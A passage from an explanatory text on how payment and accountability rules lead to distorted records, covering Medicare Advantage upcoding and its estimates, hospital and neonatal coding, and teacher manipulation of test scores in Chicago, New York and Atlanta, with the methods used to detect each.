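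A member with a score of 1.00 therefore brings the insurer $10,000. If the same member's score rises by 6.4%, the subsidy rises by $640, to $10,640. A single diagnosis can add much more. In the years Geruso and Layton studied, "diabetes with acute complications" added about $3,400 a year.

The score counts only diagnoses from the previous calendar year, so even an incurable disease has to be recorded again every year. Doctors do most of the recording, and to influence them, an insurer can pay a group of doctors a share of the risk-adjusted subsidy. It can also hire a contractor to search doctors' notes for conditions missing from the bill and report them to CMS without telling the doctor or the patient. If a member with a known condition hasn't seen a doctor all year, the insurer can send a nurse to the member's home.

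The contractor's search is selective recording, as defined for the clinic, and a home visit that leads to no treatment is padding. Geruso and Layton call both of these "upcoding", along with relabelling and fraud. They define upcoding as the difference between a person's score in a private plan and the score that person would have had in traditional Medicare, whether or not the extra diagnoses are true.

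### Telling upcoding from sicker members

A plan can have a high average score because it codes intensively or because sick people join it. Geruso and Layton avoid this ambiguity by looking at the average score of everyone in a county, whichever payment system they are in.

In a hypothetical county of 1,000 people, 200 are in private plans with an average score of 0.80, and 800 are in traditional Medicare with an average of 1.05, so the county average is 1.00. If 100 people with scores of 0.90 move to private plans, the private average rises to 0.83 and the traditional average to 1.07, even though nobody's health or coding has changed. The county average stays at 1.00 because moving people between groups doesn't change the total. If each person who moves also gains 0.064 points from more intensive coding, the county average rises to 1.0064. Dividing that 0.0064 increase by the 0.10 increase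 in the private plans' share of the population gives a slope of 0.064, which equals the coding difference.

Private enrolment grew quickly after 2006, when Medicare began to cover prescription drugs, and much faster in some counties than in others. Across 3,128 counties between 2006 and 2011, Geruso and Layton found that the average score rose by 0.64 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of people in private plans. A private plan therefore raised its members' scores by about 6.4% in the first year. About 39% of a county's Medicare population would have had to become diabetic for a real decline in health to raise its average score by that much.

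The estimate would be wrong if private plans happened to grow fastest where people were becoming sicker, but the timing makes this unlikely. Someone who switches to a private plan in January spends the first year with a score based on diagnoses from traditional Medicare, so upcoding can't affect the county's average until the following year. Geruso and Layton found no effect in the year of the switch and a clear one the year after. Private enrolment also had no relation to changes in death rates or in the part of the score that depends only on age and sex. In the counties with an independent cancer registry, it had no relation to new cancer cases either.

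By the second year the difference reached 8.7%. Part of this rise may come from people who join at 65, whose diagnoses can take two years to enter their scores. But insurers may also record more diagnoses the longer they have a member, for instance by printing last year's diagnoses on the doctor's form. Data from Massachusetts support this second explanation. Geruso and Layton followed about 45,000 people there as they turned 65 and left their previous insurance for one of the two systems. They calculated the scores themselves from each period's claims, so there was no delay. Before 65, the scores of the two groups moved in parallel. Afterwards, scores rose faster in private plans, and the difference reached about 10% after three years. The data cover only one state and one age group, but the result is similar to the estimate from county averages, which used a different method.

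Plans differed widely from this average. Health maintenance organisations, which work with a limited network of doctors, raised scores by around 10%. Plans owned by hospitals or doctors' groups raised them by about 16%, compared with 6% for all other plans. An insurer that owns the practice, or is owned by it, can make coding part of the job, while one that deals with independent doctors has to persuade them. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, plans with this shared ownership seem to have a higher gaming ability, though Geruso and Layton accept that they might differ from other plans in other ways. Geruso and Layton found no significant difference between for-profit and non-profit plans.

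### Newer estimates

A more recent study, *Insurer-Level Estimates of Revenue From Differential Coding in Medicare Advantage* (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, 2025), estimates the difference for individual insurers, covering 697 contracts run by 193 insurers. According to a trade-press report, Becker's *Medicare Advantage coding differences drove $33B in extra payments*, the researchers used two components, persistence (how often a diagnosis recorded in one year appears again in the next) and how often new diagnoses appear. Both matter because each score is recalculated from scratch every year.

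For 2021, the average risk score in private plans was 1.26, compared with 1.07 for a similar group in traditional Medicare. The difference brought insurers an estimated $33 billion in extra payments. UnitedHealth received 42% of that, and its scores were 0.28 higher than they would have been under traditional coding. Kaiser Permanente, another large insurer, coded only slightly more intensively than traditional Medicare. The estimates could be off if members of private plans differed in health from the comparison group in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for.

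*Coding intensity variation in Medicare Advantage* (2025) uses deaths as an independent measure of how ill members are, because an insurer can add a diagnosis to a member's record but can't easily change whether the member survives the year. If a plan's members look sicker in their records than people elsewhere but die no more often, the plan's risk scores are probably inflated. In 2014 data, estimated inflation averaged 8.4%. It ranged from 3.4% to 12.7% among the eight largest insurers and from 1.1% to 22.2% among the 20 largest contracts.

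This method has its own weakness, since a plan that keeps sick people alive through good care could look like one that exaggerates their illnesses. Measured inflation was indeed higher in plans with high quality ratings. Still, deaths and county averages are very different kinds of evidence, and both show that private plans record more illness than traditional Medicare would for the same people, and that provider-owned plans do so more than other private plans.

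The most recent official figures are in *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare. Scores in private plans were about 14% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare in 2024, and are projected to be about 10% higher in 2026. MedPAC expects private plans to cost $76 billion more in 2026 than traditional Medicare would for the same members. Coding accounts for $22 billion of this. Favourable selection accounts for $57 billion, because the people who join tend to cost less than their scores predict, even before the insurer does anything. Favourable selection is therefore a larger cause of overpayment than upcoding, though both raise costs because payments depend on the score.

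### One deflator for every insurer

The law makes CMS reduce every private plan's scores by at least 5.9% to offset more intensive coding. CMS could choose a larger reduction but never has. Hennessy and Goodhart's analysis suggests that a percentage reduction can restore accuracy when everyone inflates by the same percentage, but insurers inflate by different percentages. Suppose a member would score 1.00 in traditional Medicare and the base payment is $10,000. After a 5.9% reduction, an insurer that reports 1.00 is paid $9,410, while one that inflates the score by more than about 6.3% is paid more than $10,000.

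| How the insurer codes | Score | Subsidy before the reduction | Subsidy after it | Compared with $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like traditional Medicare | 1.00 | $10,000 | $9,410 | −$590 |
| 6.4% higher | 1.064 | $10,640 | $10,012 | +$12 |
| 16% higher | 1.16 | $11,600 | $10,916 | +$916 |
| 20% higher | 1.20 | $12,000 | $11,292 | +$1,292 |

The reduction almost exactly offsets the extra coding of an insurer at Geruso and Layton's average. It penalises an insurer that codes like traditional Medicare and leaves the most intensive coders with most of their gain. MedPAC estimates that 16% of members in 2024 were in plans that coded below the official adjustment, while eight insurers coded more than 20% above traditional Medicare. Insurers can attract members by spending the extra money on dental care or lower charges, so a company that codes less intensively loses customers as well as revenue.

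A larger uniform reduction would lower total spending but do more harm to the insurers that code least. It would also do little to discourage coding. After a 5.9% cut, the $3,400 diagnosis is still worth about $3,200, and finding it costs the insurer the same as before.

CBPP's *Medicare Advantage Upcoding, Overpayments Require Attention*, an older article from an American policy institute, suggests separate reductions for plans with low, medium and high coding intensity. This would remove some of the unfairness. But CMS would have to measure each plan's coding accurately, and any plan with unusually sick members would argue, sometimes correctly, that it was in the wrong group. MedPAC (2026), in a research presentation, acknowledges that after allowing for demographics, its method attributes the whole difference in scores to coding and none to worse health.

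### Missing diagnoses in traditional Medicare

Insurers can reply that the extra diagnoses are real, and that traditional Medicare has too few because its doctors have no reason to write them all down. MedPAC lists both more thorough documentation and fraudulent data as causes of the difference, and says that the available data are often not enough to tell them apart.

The reply is a better defence of the insurers' honesty than of the payments, because CMS sets its prices from traditional Medicare's incomplete records. Suppose that 20 people in every 100 have a disease that adds $5,000 a year to the cost of their care, but doctors in traditional Medicare record it for only ten. The other ten are counted among the 90 people without the diagnosis and raise that group's average cost by about $556. CMS therefore pays an extra $556 for each person without the diagnosis and $5,000 for each person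 with it. For 100 people coded as in traditional Medicare, the extra payments total about $100,000 (90 × $556 + 10 × $5,000), which matches the cost of the disease.

A private insurer with 100 similar members now finds and records all 20 cases. It receives 80 × $556 + 20 × $5,000, or about $144,000, for a disease that still costs $100,000. Every diagnosis is true, but the government overpays by about $444 a member because the insurer records cases more completely than traditional Medicare does.

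Better records could still be worth paying for if they led to better treatment. Geruso and Layton acknowledge this, but point out that an insurer's decision to pay for them doesn't depend on whether patients benefit. If a contractor charges $1.00 to find diagnoses that bring in $1.50, the insurer will hire the contractor even if the patients gain nothing.

Audits of medical charts can test part of the insurers' reply. CMS samples members from a contract and checks whether their medical records support the diagnoses the insurer submitted. Poor record-keeping in traditional Medicare can't explain any diagnoses that lack support. But these audits find only unsupported diagnoses. To learn how many real diagnoses traditional Medicare leaves out, the same reviewers would have to read charts from both systems, and CBPP notes that CMS did not audit the diagnoses that doctors submitted in traditional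 Medicare. CMS has announced that it intends to audit all private contracts, which would produce a much better count of unsupported diagnoses but would not show how many are missing from traditional Medicare.

Looking at treatment is a cheaper way to check diagnoses. A doctor who believes a patient has Parkinson's disease will usually prescribe something for it, while a diagnosis added only for payment needs no prescription. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* (Chang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied 128,455 people who left traditional Medicare for a private plan in 2019. Their earlier scores gave a common starting point because all of them had just spent a year under the traditional rules. The researchers adjusted for those scores, compared contracts within the same area, and combined the results into a national ranking. In Los Angeles County, the adjusted share of members recorded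 as having diabetes with complications ranged from 13% to 18% across contracts.

Members with a given diagnosis received the matching drugs and procedures less often in contracts that ranked high for coding. This could indicate misreporting, since patients might be expected to receive treatment at least as often if these contracts were merely better at finding real disease. But the gap could also arise because thorough screening finds milder cases that need no drugs, or because a plan may be slow to approve treatment for people who need it. Chang and colleagues therefore treat a high rank as a reason to audit a contract first, not as proof of misreporting.

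### The Kaiser Permanente settlement

Statistical comparisons can estimate how much extra illness an insurer records, but they don't show how its staff came to record it. Former employees and investigators can explain this. Kaiser and its affiliated doctors' groups settled claims about their 2009 to 2018 coding in California and Colorado, according to the Justice Department's press release of 14 January 2026, *Kaiser Permanente Affiliates Pay $556M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*.

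The government alleged that Kaiser searched patients' histories for conditions it had not yet submitted for payment. It then sent doctors "queries" urging them to add these conditions to the notes of past visits, often months and sometimes more than a year later. Managers allegedly set targets for individual doctors and facilities, singled out those who fell short, and linked bonuses to the results. The government said that Kaiser's own doctors had warned that the claims were false and that its compliance office had identified the problem.

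KFF Health News' *Kaiser Permanente To Pay $556 Million in Record Medicare Advantage Fraud Settlement* reports that the complaint alleged about half a million added diagnoses and about $1 billion in improper payments, or roughly $2,000 per diagnosis. Kaiser settled without admitting wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the allegations. Kaiser said that it settled to avoid a long and costly case, and that the dispute was about how to interpret Medicare's billing requirements.

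The disagreement about interpretation matters because a diagnosis can be true of the patient and still break the rules. Medicare requires the condition to have needed or affected care at a face-to-face visit. The Justice Department's *Government Intervenes in False Claims Act Lawsuits Against Kaiser Permanente Affiliates* (2021) alleges that some diagnoses were of conditions the patients did not have and that others had played no part in the visit. Only the first kind makes patients look sicker than they are. Data on deaths or county averages cannot distinguish the two, because a real but irrelevant diagnosis raises the score as much as an invented one.

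Late additions also weaken chart audits. An auditor compares the insurer's submission with the doctor's notes, but if the insurer has persuaded the doctor to change the notes, the two will agree. Unless the date of the change reveals what happened, the auditor needs to see the query that prompted it, and those who know about the queries work for the insurer. Two former Kaiser employees, a doctor and a trainer in medical coding, brought the suits that led to the settlement and will share in $95 million of the proceeds. This resembles Kleven and colleagues' account of large firms, where a secret becomes hard to keep when many employees know it. Here, though, the payment came in 2026, 13 years after the first suit.

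If the complaint was right, Kaiser gained about $1 billion and paid back $556 million, so the practice would have been profitable even if it had been certain to be caught. This calculation leaves out legal costs and damage to Kaiser's reputation, and it doesn't account for what Kaiser would have had to pay if it had lost in court.

Kaiser appeared to code almost like traditional Medicare in the *Annals* figures, but those are for 2021, three years after the period the settlement covers, so the company may have changed its practices. A low average also doesn't rule out improper additions in particular places. An insurer's total would look normal if it added diagnoses that don't belong but missed as many that do.

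### What happens when the formula changes

CMS has tried to make the score itself harder to manipulate with a new model, V28, which it phased in between 2024 and 2026. The model removed about 2,000 diagnosis codes that CMS considered especially easy to add for payment (Adler, Feyman and Ippolito, 2026, *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage*). This resembles Frankel and Kartik's advice to put less weight on figures that are easy to manipulate, except that the removed codes get no weight at all. It also deals with unequal coding better than a uniform reduction does, because an insurer loses money only for the vulnerable codes it used. MedPAC estimates that the model reduced the coding difference by 2.9 percentage points in each year of its introduction and made insurers more alike.

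Estimates differ on how much of the problem remains. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo from an advocacy group for Medicare Advantage, cites an analysis by leaders of CMS that put the coding difference at 1.5–2%, compared with an earlier MedPAC estimate of 10%. Both estimates account for the 5.9% reduction, but the 10% was for 2025, and MedPAC's estimate for 2026 is about 4%. The disagreement is therefore between about 4% and 1.5–2%, which is much narrower than the memo implies.

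Part of the remaining difference may come from different assumptions about how insurers behave. The CMS officials took diagnoses from 2022 and calculated what the scores would have been under V28. Adler and colleagues point out that this assumes insurers won't respond to the new model, so it probably overstates how much V28 achieves. V28 had not taken effect in 2022, so insurers had no reason to search especially hard for the conditions it would reward. A health authority makes the same mistake when it fits its payment rule to old records and expects them to stay the same. MedPAC's projection includes some early responses because it uses scores up to 2024, but MedPAC warns that coding may change further as insurers adapt.

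Dementia diagnoses provide some evidence of how insurers adapt to payment rules. Medicare stopped paying private plans extra for dementia in 2014, partly because of concerns about upcoding, and began again in 2020. New dementia diagnoses in private plans then rose by 11.5% relative to traditional Medicare, according to a Senate report quoted by KFF Health News. The payment can't have caused the disease, so the rise must have come from changes in who was tested or what doctors wrote down. Some of the new diagnoses may well have been correct, since doctors often miss early dementia, but insurers took a renewed interest in finding it when the extra payments resumed.

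The main changes for 2027 concern where diagnoses come from. In its *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026), CMS kept V28 and the minimum 5.9% reduction, but decided to stop counting diagnoses from "unlinked" chart reviews, which insurers submit without connecting them to a specific visit, except for people who move from one private insurer to another. CMS expects this to lower scores by 1.53% on average, or 1.78% without the exception. It also excluded diagnoses from appointments held only by telephone, which does not change the average score.

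An insurer can respond by looking for a visit to link each diagnosis to. Unlinked reviews added an estimated 1.8% to scores in 2021, according to comments by Fiedler (2026) published by the Brookings Institution. Unless these reviews now add much more, CMS seems to assume in its forecast that insurers will recover only a small fraction of the lost diagnoses. Insurers can also still get diagnoses from other sources. Arnold Ventures (2026), the philanthropic organisation that funded the *Annals* study, cites a MedPAC finding that chart reviews of all kinds and health risk assessments, such as those on home visits, account for about half of the coding difference. CMS expects the underlying trend in coding to raise scores by 2.50% in 2027, more than the new exclusion will lower them.

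### Hospitals, infections and birth weights

Hospitals face similar but simpler incentives, because traditional Medicare pays them a fixed price per admission based on the diagnosis. Many diagnoses have two prices, with a higher one for patients with complications. In 1988, Medicare changed the rules for these pairs, which altered the price of 43% of admissions. Leemore Dafny's *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?* (2005) found that hospitals moved patients into the codes whose prices had risen most. They didn't admit noticeably more patients with those diagnoses or treat them more intensively, so they responded mainly by changing their coding. For-profit hospitals responded more strongly than others, a difference that Geruso and Layton did not find among insurers.

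A penalty can also lead hospitals to miscode infections. Medicare withholds money from hospitals when patients catch certain infections during their stay, but pays for treating infections that patients already had on arrival. The hospital itself reports which it was, so it can turn a penalty into a payment by changing one entry. In *Evidence of Upcoding in Pay-for-Performance Programs* (2019), Hamsa Bastani, Joel Goh and Mohsen Bayati compared American states with stricter and weaker rules on reporting such events. From contradictions between the two kinds of infection record, they estimated that about 10,000 of 60,000 claims a year for infections present on admission were for infections caught in hospital. Some of these may be honest mistakes, since an infection can begin before anyone notices it.

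Payment rules can distort even records of birth weight, which a nurse can read off a scale. Since 2003, German hospitals have received much more for premature babies whose weight falls below any of eight thresholds. *What explains DRG upcoding in neonatology?* (Jürges and Köberlein, 2015) found too many recorded weights just below the thresholds and too few just above them. It estimated that hospitals had moved at least 12,000 babies into a lower weight class and gained more than €100 million. The shift was larger where the payment jumped more, and in hospitals that went on to treat the baby and so received the money.

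Parents can't aim for a weight of 1,490 grams instead of 1,510, so this bunching is much harder to explain by real changes than a cluster of factories just inside a pollution limit. Among babies of the same weight, hospitals tended to lower the recorded weights of those likely to need more expensive care. Staff may have been correcting, in their own favour, for a price list that took too little account of how ill a baby was. The payments may therefore have matched the cost of care somewhat better, but anyone who later used those weights to study premature birth would be working with altered figures.

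## Altered and selective testing in schools

The German hospitals that recorded lower birth weights received the extra money themselves, but a teacher who corrects a pupil's answers may gain nothing when the pupil passes the exam and the school avoids a sanction. Schools can therefore be used to test the assumption, made in most of the models, that people distort records because they personally stand to gain or lose.

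### Answer sheets in Chicago

Every May, pupils in Chicago's public elementary schools took the Iowa Test of Basic Skills, a multiple-choice exam. Schools received the exams a week or two beforehand. After the test, staff erased stray marks on the answer sheets and darkened faint ones, which gave them a chance to change answers. In the working paper *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) looked for signs of changed answers in grades 3 to 7 between 1993 and 2000. They had every pupil's answer to every question but not the sheets themselves, so they couldn't check for erasures.

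Their method starts with test scores. If a teacher supplies the answers, the class's scores jump, but the pupils have learned nothing that will help them the following year. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain, from 0 to 1, against other classes in the same subject, grade and year. They then ranked the gain that the same pupils made a year later, and combined the two:

SCORE = (rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

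A class that ranks 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next gets 0.95² + (1 − 0.10)², or about 1.71. If an excellent teacher produced the first year's rank, the pupils should keep much of what they learned. They might rank 0.50 the next year, which gives 0.95² + (1 − 0.50)², or about 1.15.

Scores can also jump and fall back by luck, so Jacob and Levitt looked at the answers too. They used each pupil's background and other test scores to predict how likely that pupil was to choose each answer. They then ranked classes on four signs of tampering:

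- a block of identical answers to consecutive questions that was very unlikely to arise by chance
- unusually similar answers across the whole test
- answers that were extremely similar on a few questions but not on the rest
- correct answers to hard questions combined with wrong answers to easy ones

In one class, more than half of the pupils gave the same answers to nine consecutive difficult questions towards the end of the test. The class gained 1.7 years' worth of progress, compared with an average of 0.9, and its scores fell the following year. Only the pupils who shared those answers had the large rise and fall.

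Jacob and Levitt estimated how many classes cheated by counting those with both volatile scores and strange answers, then subtracting the number expected by chance. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 classes have volatile scores and 50 have strange answers. If the two are unrelated in honest classes, only two or three classes should have both. If 14 do, about 11 or 12 of them have probably cheated, though the calculation can't show which ones. In the actual study, Jacob and Levitt took the chance rates from classes with only moderately unusual results, where cheating should be rare.

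They estimated that staff had cheated on any one section of the test in 1.1–2.1% of classes, depending on how extreme a result had to be to count as cheating. They estimated that staff had cheated on at least one of the four sections in 3.4–5.6% of classes, which they summarised as 4–5%, or about 200 classrooms a year.

### What the method misses

Jacob and Levitt describe their estimate as a minimum. It leaves out teachers who gave pupils extra time, as well as classes where nearly every pupil's test ended with the same string of answers, such as a long row of Bs. This pattern seemed quite common. Staff had probably filled in the blanks, but a teacher could claim to have taught pupils to guess this way as a test-taking strategy.

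The method also misses many cases of the cheating it is designed to find. Jacob and Levitt tested it by altering real answer sheets in their data, either in consecutive blocks or at scattered questions. For comparison, they simulated a good teacher who produced the same improvement honestly.

| Answers improved | Detected if in blocks | Detected if scattered | Honest classes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
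| 3 answers for a quarter of the class | Under 4% | Under 2% | About 1% |
| 6 answers for half the class | Over 50% | Over a third | Under 3% |
| 9 answers for the whole class | About 90% | About 90% | Nearly 40% |

The last row is not alarming, because honest teachers rarely produce such large gains. Only about one class in 1,000 improved that much. False accusations raise the estimate, but missed cases probably outnumber them, so the estimate is probably too low.

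Other checks also suggest that staff were cheating. When Jacob and Levitt assigned pupils to imaginary classes at random, the method found no cheating. Classes that seemed to have cheated on one section were about ten times as likely as others to have cheated on another. Pupils who copied from each other would probably do so again the next year, but pupils with suspicious answers one year were hardly more likely than others to have them the next. Cheating was most common in third grade, the only grade in which teachers could test their own pupils.

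### Probation, retention and the retests

In 1996, Chicago began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading. If a school failed to improve, the city could close it and dismiss or reassign its staff. At about the same time, the city stopped promoting pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 who scored below a minimum in reading or mathematics. These pupils had to attend summer school, and repeated the year if they failed again.

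Averaged over all classes, the increase in cheating after these changes was not statistically significant. It was much clearer in weak classes, where the new rules were most likely to matter. In a class one standard deviation below average, the probation rule raised the cheating rate on a given section by 0.43 percentage points and the retention rule raised it by about 0.65, compared with an average rate of 1.1%. Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change. *To Catch a Cheat*, a later article by Jacob and Levitt in Education Next, reports relative increases of 29% and 43% in weak classes. These figures fit the earlier ones if the cheating rate in weak classes was about 1.5% before the changes.

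The retention rule had the larger estimated effect, although it penalised pupils and didn't directly affect teachers' pay or jobs. Teachers may have cheated to keep their pupils from repeating a year. But they were less likely to change answers for pupils whose scores didn't count in the official results, which suggests that the school's reputation mattered to them as well.

In 2002, the head of Chicago's schools invited the economists Jacob and Levitt to help choose classes for a retest. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports the results for 117 classrooms. They suspected cheating in 76 of these and used the others as comparisons. Three or four weeks after the original exam, specially trained staff from the central office gave the pupils a different version and guarded the answer sheets closely. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year on the scale used below.

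| Type of class | Change in reading on the retest | Change in mathematics on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Strange answers and large gains | −16.2 | Below −10 |
| Strange answers, ordinary gains | −8.8 | Below −10 |
| Anonymous accusation | −6.8 | Not retested |
| Large gains, ordinary answers | Slight rise | −3.3 |
| Chosen at random | −2.3 (both subjects) | −2.3 (both subjects) |

On a retest within a month, reading scores in the most suspicious classes fell by more than a year's progress. Pupils may not have tried as hard because they knew the retest wouldn't affect them, but pupils in the comparison classes knew this too, and their scores barely changed. The retests also cleared teachers whose pupils had made large, genuine gains. The most useful sign of cheating was a class getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

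The school system opened investigations into 29 classrooms. Before then, Jacob and Levitt knew of only one or two cases in which the city had disciplined anyone for cheating on the test, so the expected penalty, pF in the audit models, was close to zero. Even so, the method found cheating in only about one class in 20, which suggests that most teachers had other reasons not to alter answers.

### The pass mark in New York

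Teachers could help pupils more easily on the Regents Examinations, New York's high-school exit exams, because teachers at the pupil's own school marked them, including the essays and other open questions. A pupil needed 65 out of 100 in each of five core subjects for a Regents diploma, and for some years 55 was enough for a less prestigious one. Schools had to mark mathematics and science papers a second time if they scored between 60 and 64.

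Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, found that too few pupils scored just below the pass marks and too many at or just above them. To measure this bunching, they set aside the scores that a marker could easily move across a pass mark and fitted a smooth curve to the rest. They used the curve to estimate how many pupils would have received each of the excluded scores from an impartial marker.

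Suppose the curve predicts 1,000 papers between 60 and 64, but only 560 appear there, and 440 more than expected appear at or just above 65. Markers would then have moved about 44% of the marginal papers over the line. In practice the shortage and the excess differ slightly, so Dee and colleagues averaged them. They estimated that teachers in New York City raised about 44% of the marginal scores between 2004 and 2010, or nearly 6% of all core exams.

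Pupils couldn't have produced this pattern by aiming for 65, because only markers had the charts that converted raw marks into final scores. Resits don't explain it, since the researchers counted only first attempts. Honest re-marking doesn't explain it either, because it would have lowered some scores and moved others well past the pass mark. In mathematics and science, nearly all the excess was at exactly 55 and 65. The city's younger pupils also took tests with important pass marks, but the state marked those centrally and the scores showed no bunching.

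The English exam results fit the threshold model, in which only reporters close to the cutoff have reason to alter their figures. One extra essay mark usually added four points to the final score, enough to raise a 61 to the cutoff of 65, while a 60 needed two extra marks. Teachers seem to have raised far fewer of the 60s to 65. They also altered fewer mathematics and science scores, possibly because changing a multiple-choice answer is harder to excuse than giving an essay the benefit of the doubt.

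The practice ended soon after it became public. In February 2011, the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times published analyses of the scores, and an official admitted that the state had known about the anomaly for some time. In May, the state banned schools from re-marking papers just below the pass mark. The city then tried central marking in some schools in 2012 and extended it to all of them by 2013.

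| June exams | Marginal papers raised to 65, schools in the 2012 trial | Marginal papers raised to 65, other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the changes | 73% | 62% |
| 2011, after the ban on re-marking | 17% | 13% |
| 2012, central marking in trial schools only | About 0% | 12% |
| 2013, central marking everywhere | About 0% | About 0% |

The ban removed most of the manipulation even though teachers still marked their own school's papers, and central marking removed the rest. Dee and colleagues can't tell whether central marking would have been enough by itself, because no school tried it without the ban.

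### Whose stakes mattered

If New York's teachers had raised scores to protect themselves or their schools, they should have done it more often under greater pressure. Dee and colleagues tested this by comparing the share of marginal papers that teachers raised across several situations.

| Comparison | Lower stakes for staff | Higher stakes for staff |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after school accountability rules | 60% | 42% |
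| Schools that met or missed federal targets | 43.8% | 44.1% |
| Schools with a city grade of A or B, or of D or F | 42.1% | 43.4% |
| Schools without or with a staff bonus scheme | 44.2% | 41.3% |

None of these comparisons shows a substantial increase when staff had more at stake. The last is the most convincing because the city had randomly assigned schools to the bonus scheme, which offered them up to $3,000 per union member for meeting targets that included exam pass rates. The first is weaker because much else changed between 2001 and 2010, including the score pupils needed to graduate.

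Manipulation depended much more on who did the marking. Teachers raised about a quarter of marginal scores in some schools and more than half in others. A school with high manipulation in one history exam usually had high manipulation in the other, which the same teachers probably marked. Its English or science scores might be much less affected. The pattern persisted from year to year in departments that kept the same teachers and largely disappeared where all of them had left. Within a school, pupils who behaved well were also more likely to get the extra points.

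Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers mainly wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing, and that this had become a cultural norm. They infer this by ruling out other motives, not by measuring altruism. A teacher who passes a pupil also avoids a difficult conversation and perhaps another year of teaching the same course. Teachers also raised about 37% of marginal scores on optional exams in advanced mathematics, chemistry and physics, so they weren't just trying to get pupils through high school.

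The results show that people may alter a record even when they have no personal stake in it. The diploma was valuable to the pupil, which gave a marker who cared about the pupil enough reason to change the score. The benefit B in the threshold model can therefore include a benefit to someone other than the reporter. Doctors might likewise exaggerate an illness to get a patient treated, even if a health authority removed every financial reward for coding.

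Chicago's teachers did respond to new rules, but they did so by changing pupils' answers. That is a false entry, and more serious than adding a mark to a borderline essay, which is closer to relabelling and which New York's rules encouraged by inviting teachers to look again. Teachers may need more pressure to change an answer than to mark an essay generously. The two studies also measure different things, because Chicago's exam had no essays to re-mark and New York's data didn't include answers to individual questions.

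Some misreporting has little to do with self-interest or kindness. Dee and colleagues cite research by Angrist, Battistin and Vuri in southern Italy, where teachers copied pupils' answers onto official sheets. Small classes had more manipulation, and Angrist and colleagues attribute this to teachers avoiding the work of copying the answers properly.

### Pupils who don't count

A school can also raise its average through selective recording, which leaves out weak pupils without changing any answers. If 25 pupils average 60 points and the five weakest average 35, leaving out those five raises the average to 66.25, even though every remaining score is accurate.

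Jacob and Levitt cite studies by David Figlio and Lawrence Getzler, and by Julie Cullen and Randall Reback, as evidence that schools placed more pupils in special education after accountability rules took effect. These pupils were often exempt from the tests or left out of the school's results. The label can bring a child useful help, and the definition of a learning disability is vague enough for a school to defend many of these decisions, but a child's needs don't change when the state starts to publish school averages. Eric Hanushek and Margaret Raymond later compared American states and found no general rise in special-education placements when states introduced accountability, so the response may have depended on local rules.

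Schools could also remove pupils temporarily by suspending them. In a 2006 study of Florida schools, Figlio compared pupils suspended for the same incident. Schools tended to suspend low scorers for longer than high scorers, and the difference grew around the time of the test, but only in grades that took it. A seasonal change in behaviour is therefore unlikely to explain the increase.

### State scores and a national test

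Even if every pupil sits the test and nobody alters an answer, scores can rise because pupils have practised one type of question. A different test of the same subject can help to show whether they have learned more widely. In 2000, Stephen Klein and colleagues at the research organisation RAND compared Texas's own test with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test of a sample of pupils that has no consequences for their schools. Texas's gains were much larger on its own test. The gap between black and white pupils also shrank on the Texas test, but not on NAEP.

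Hanushek and Raymond replied to the wider criticism of accountability by comparing NAEP results across states, and found that scores grew faster in states that had introduced accountability. This is consistent with the Texas comparison, because accountability can improve learning while also inflating scores on a state's own tests.

NAEP is also an imperfect measure of what students know. Texas wrote its test to match what it wanted its schools to teach, and NAEP covers somewhat different material. Some of the extra gain on the Texas test could be real knowledge that NAEP doesn't test, while the rest comes from coaching, exclusions or false entries. The comparison shows that the state scores overstated general progress, but not how much each cause contributed.

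### Targets passed down the line

In Chicago, most of the evidence pointed to teachers acting separately, though the retests suggested that administrators had organised the cheating in at least two schools. In Atlanta, the pressure came from the superintendent, Beverly Hall. Every school had yearly targets for test scores, and principals who repeatedly missed them risked losing their jobs. Principals in turn pressured teachers. State investigators reported in 2011 that staff had cheated in 44 of the 56 schools they examined, and named 178 teachers and principals.

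A grand jury indicted Hall in 2013. She denied wrongdoing and died before standing trial. A superintendent in such a system can demand a score from a principal without telling anyone to change an answer. The principal can demand it from a teacher, who then has to choose between missing the target and cheating. This resembles the experiment in which people turned a dial towards profit and left the details to a program. The person with the most to gain from a false score may therefore know least about how staff produced it.

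The investigators described a culture of fear in which staff who reported cheating faced retaliation. This gave each employee more reason to keep quiet, whereas in Kleven and colleagues' model of large firms, a secret shared by so many people would be hard to keep.

### Monitors, cameras and computers

Outside monitors can show how much test scores depend on supervision. *Do the Cheated Ever Prosper?* (Apperson, Bueno and Sass, 2016) describes an experiment in Italy that sent external monitors to randomly chosen classes. The monitors reduced the proportion of correct answers by 5.5%. About a fifth of this reduction came from having a monitor in another class at the same school, so some teachers or pupils became more careful even without a monitor in their own class.

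Indonesia moved its national exams from paper to computers in stages from 2015. Emilie Berkhout and colleagues found that scores fell by about 0.4 standard deviations when schools switched. The fall was larger in schools whose earlier answers had looked suspicious, though unfamiliar screens might have caused some of it. Computers gave staff and pupils fewer opportunities to share or change answers, as the tablet tests had in Andhra Pradesh.

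### What happens to the pupils

Pupils do not always benefit from more accurate scores. In Romania, according to Dee and colleagues, cameras in exam rooms reduced fraud but also poor pupils' access to college. In Sweden, pupils whose teachers inflated a score later completed half a year to a year more education.

Dee and colleagues estimated the long-run effects in New York by comparing pupils who scored near the pass mark before and after the reforms, using pupils with higher scores to account for other changes over time. An inflated score made a pupil about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate from high school, but about 10 points less likely to complete the requirements for an advanced diploma. The extra points helped pupils who might otherwise have dropped out, but let others move on without understanding the basics. After the reforms, most pupils who narrowly failed studied the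 material again and retook the exam, and some ended up with much higher scores.

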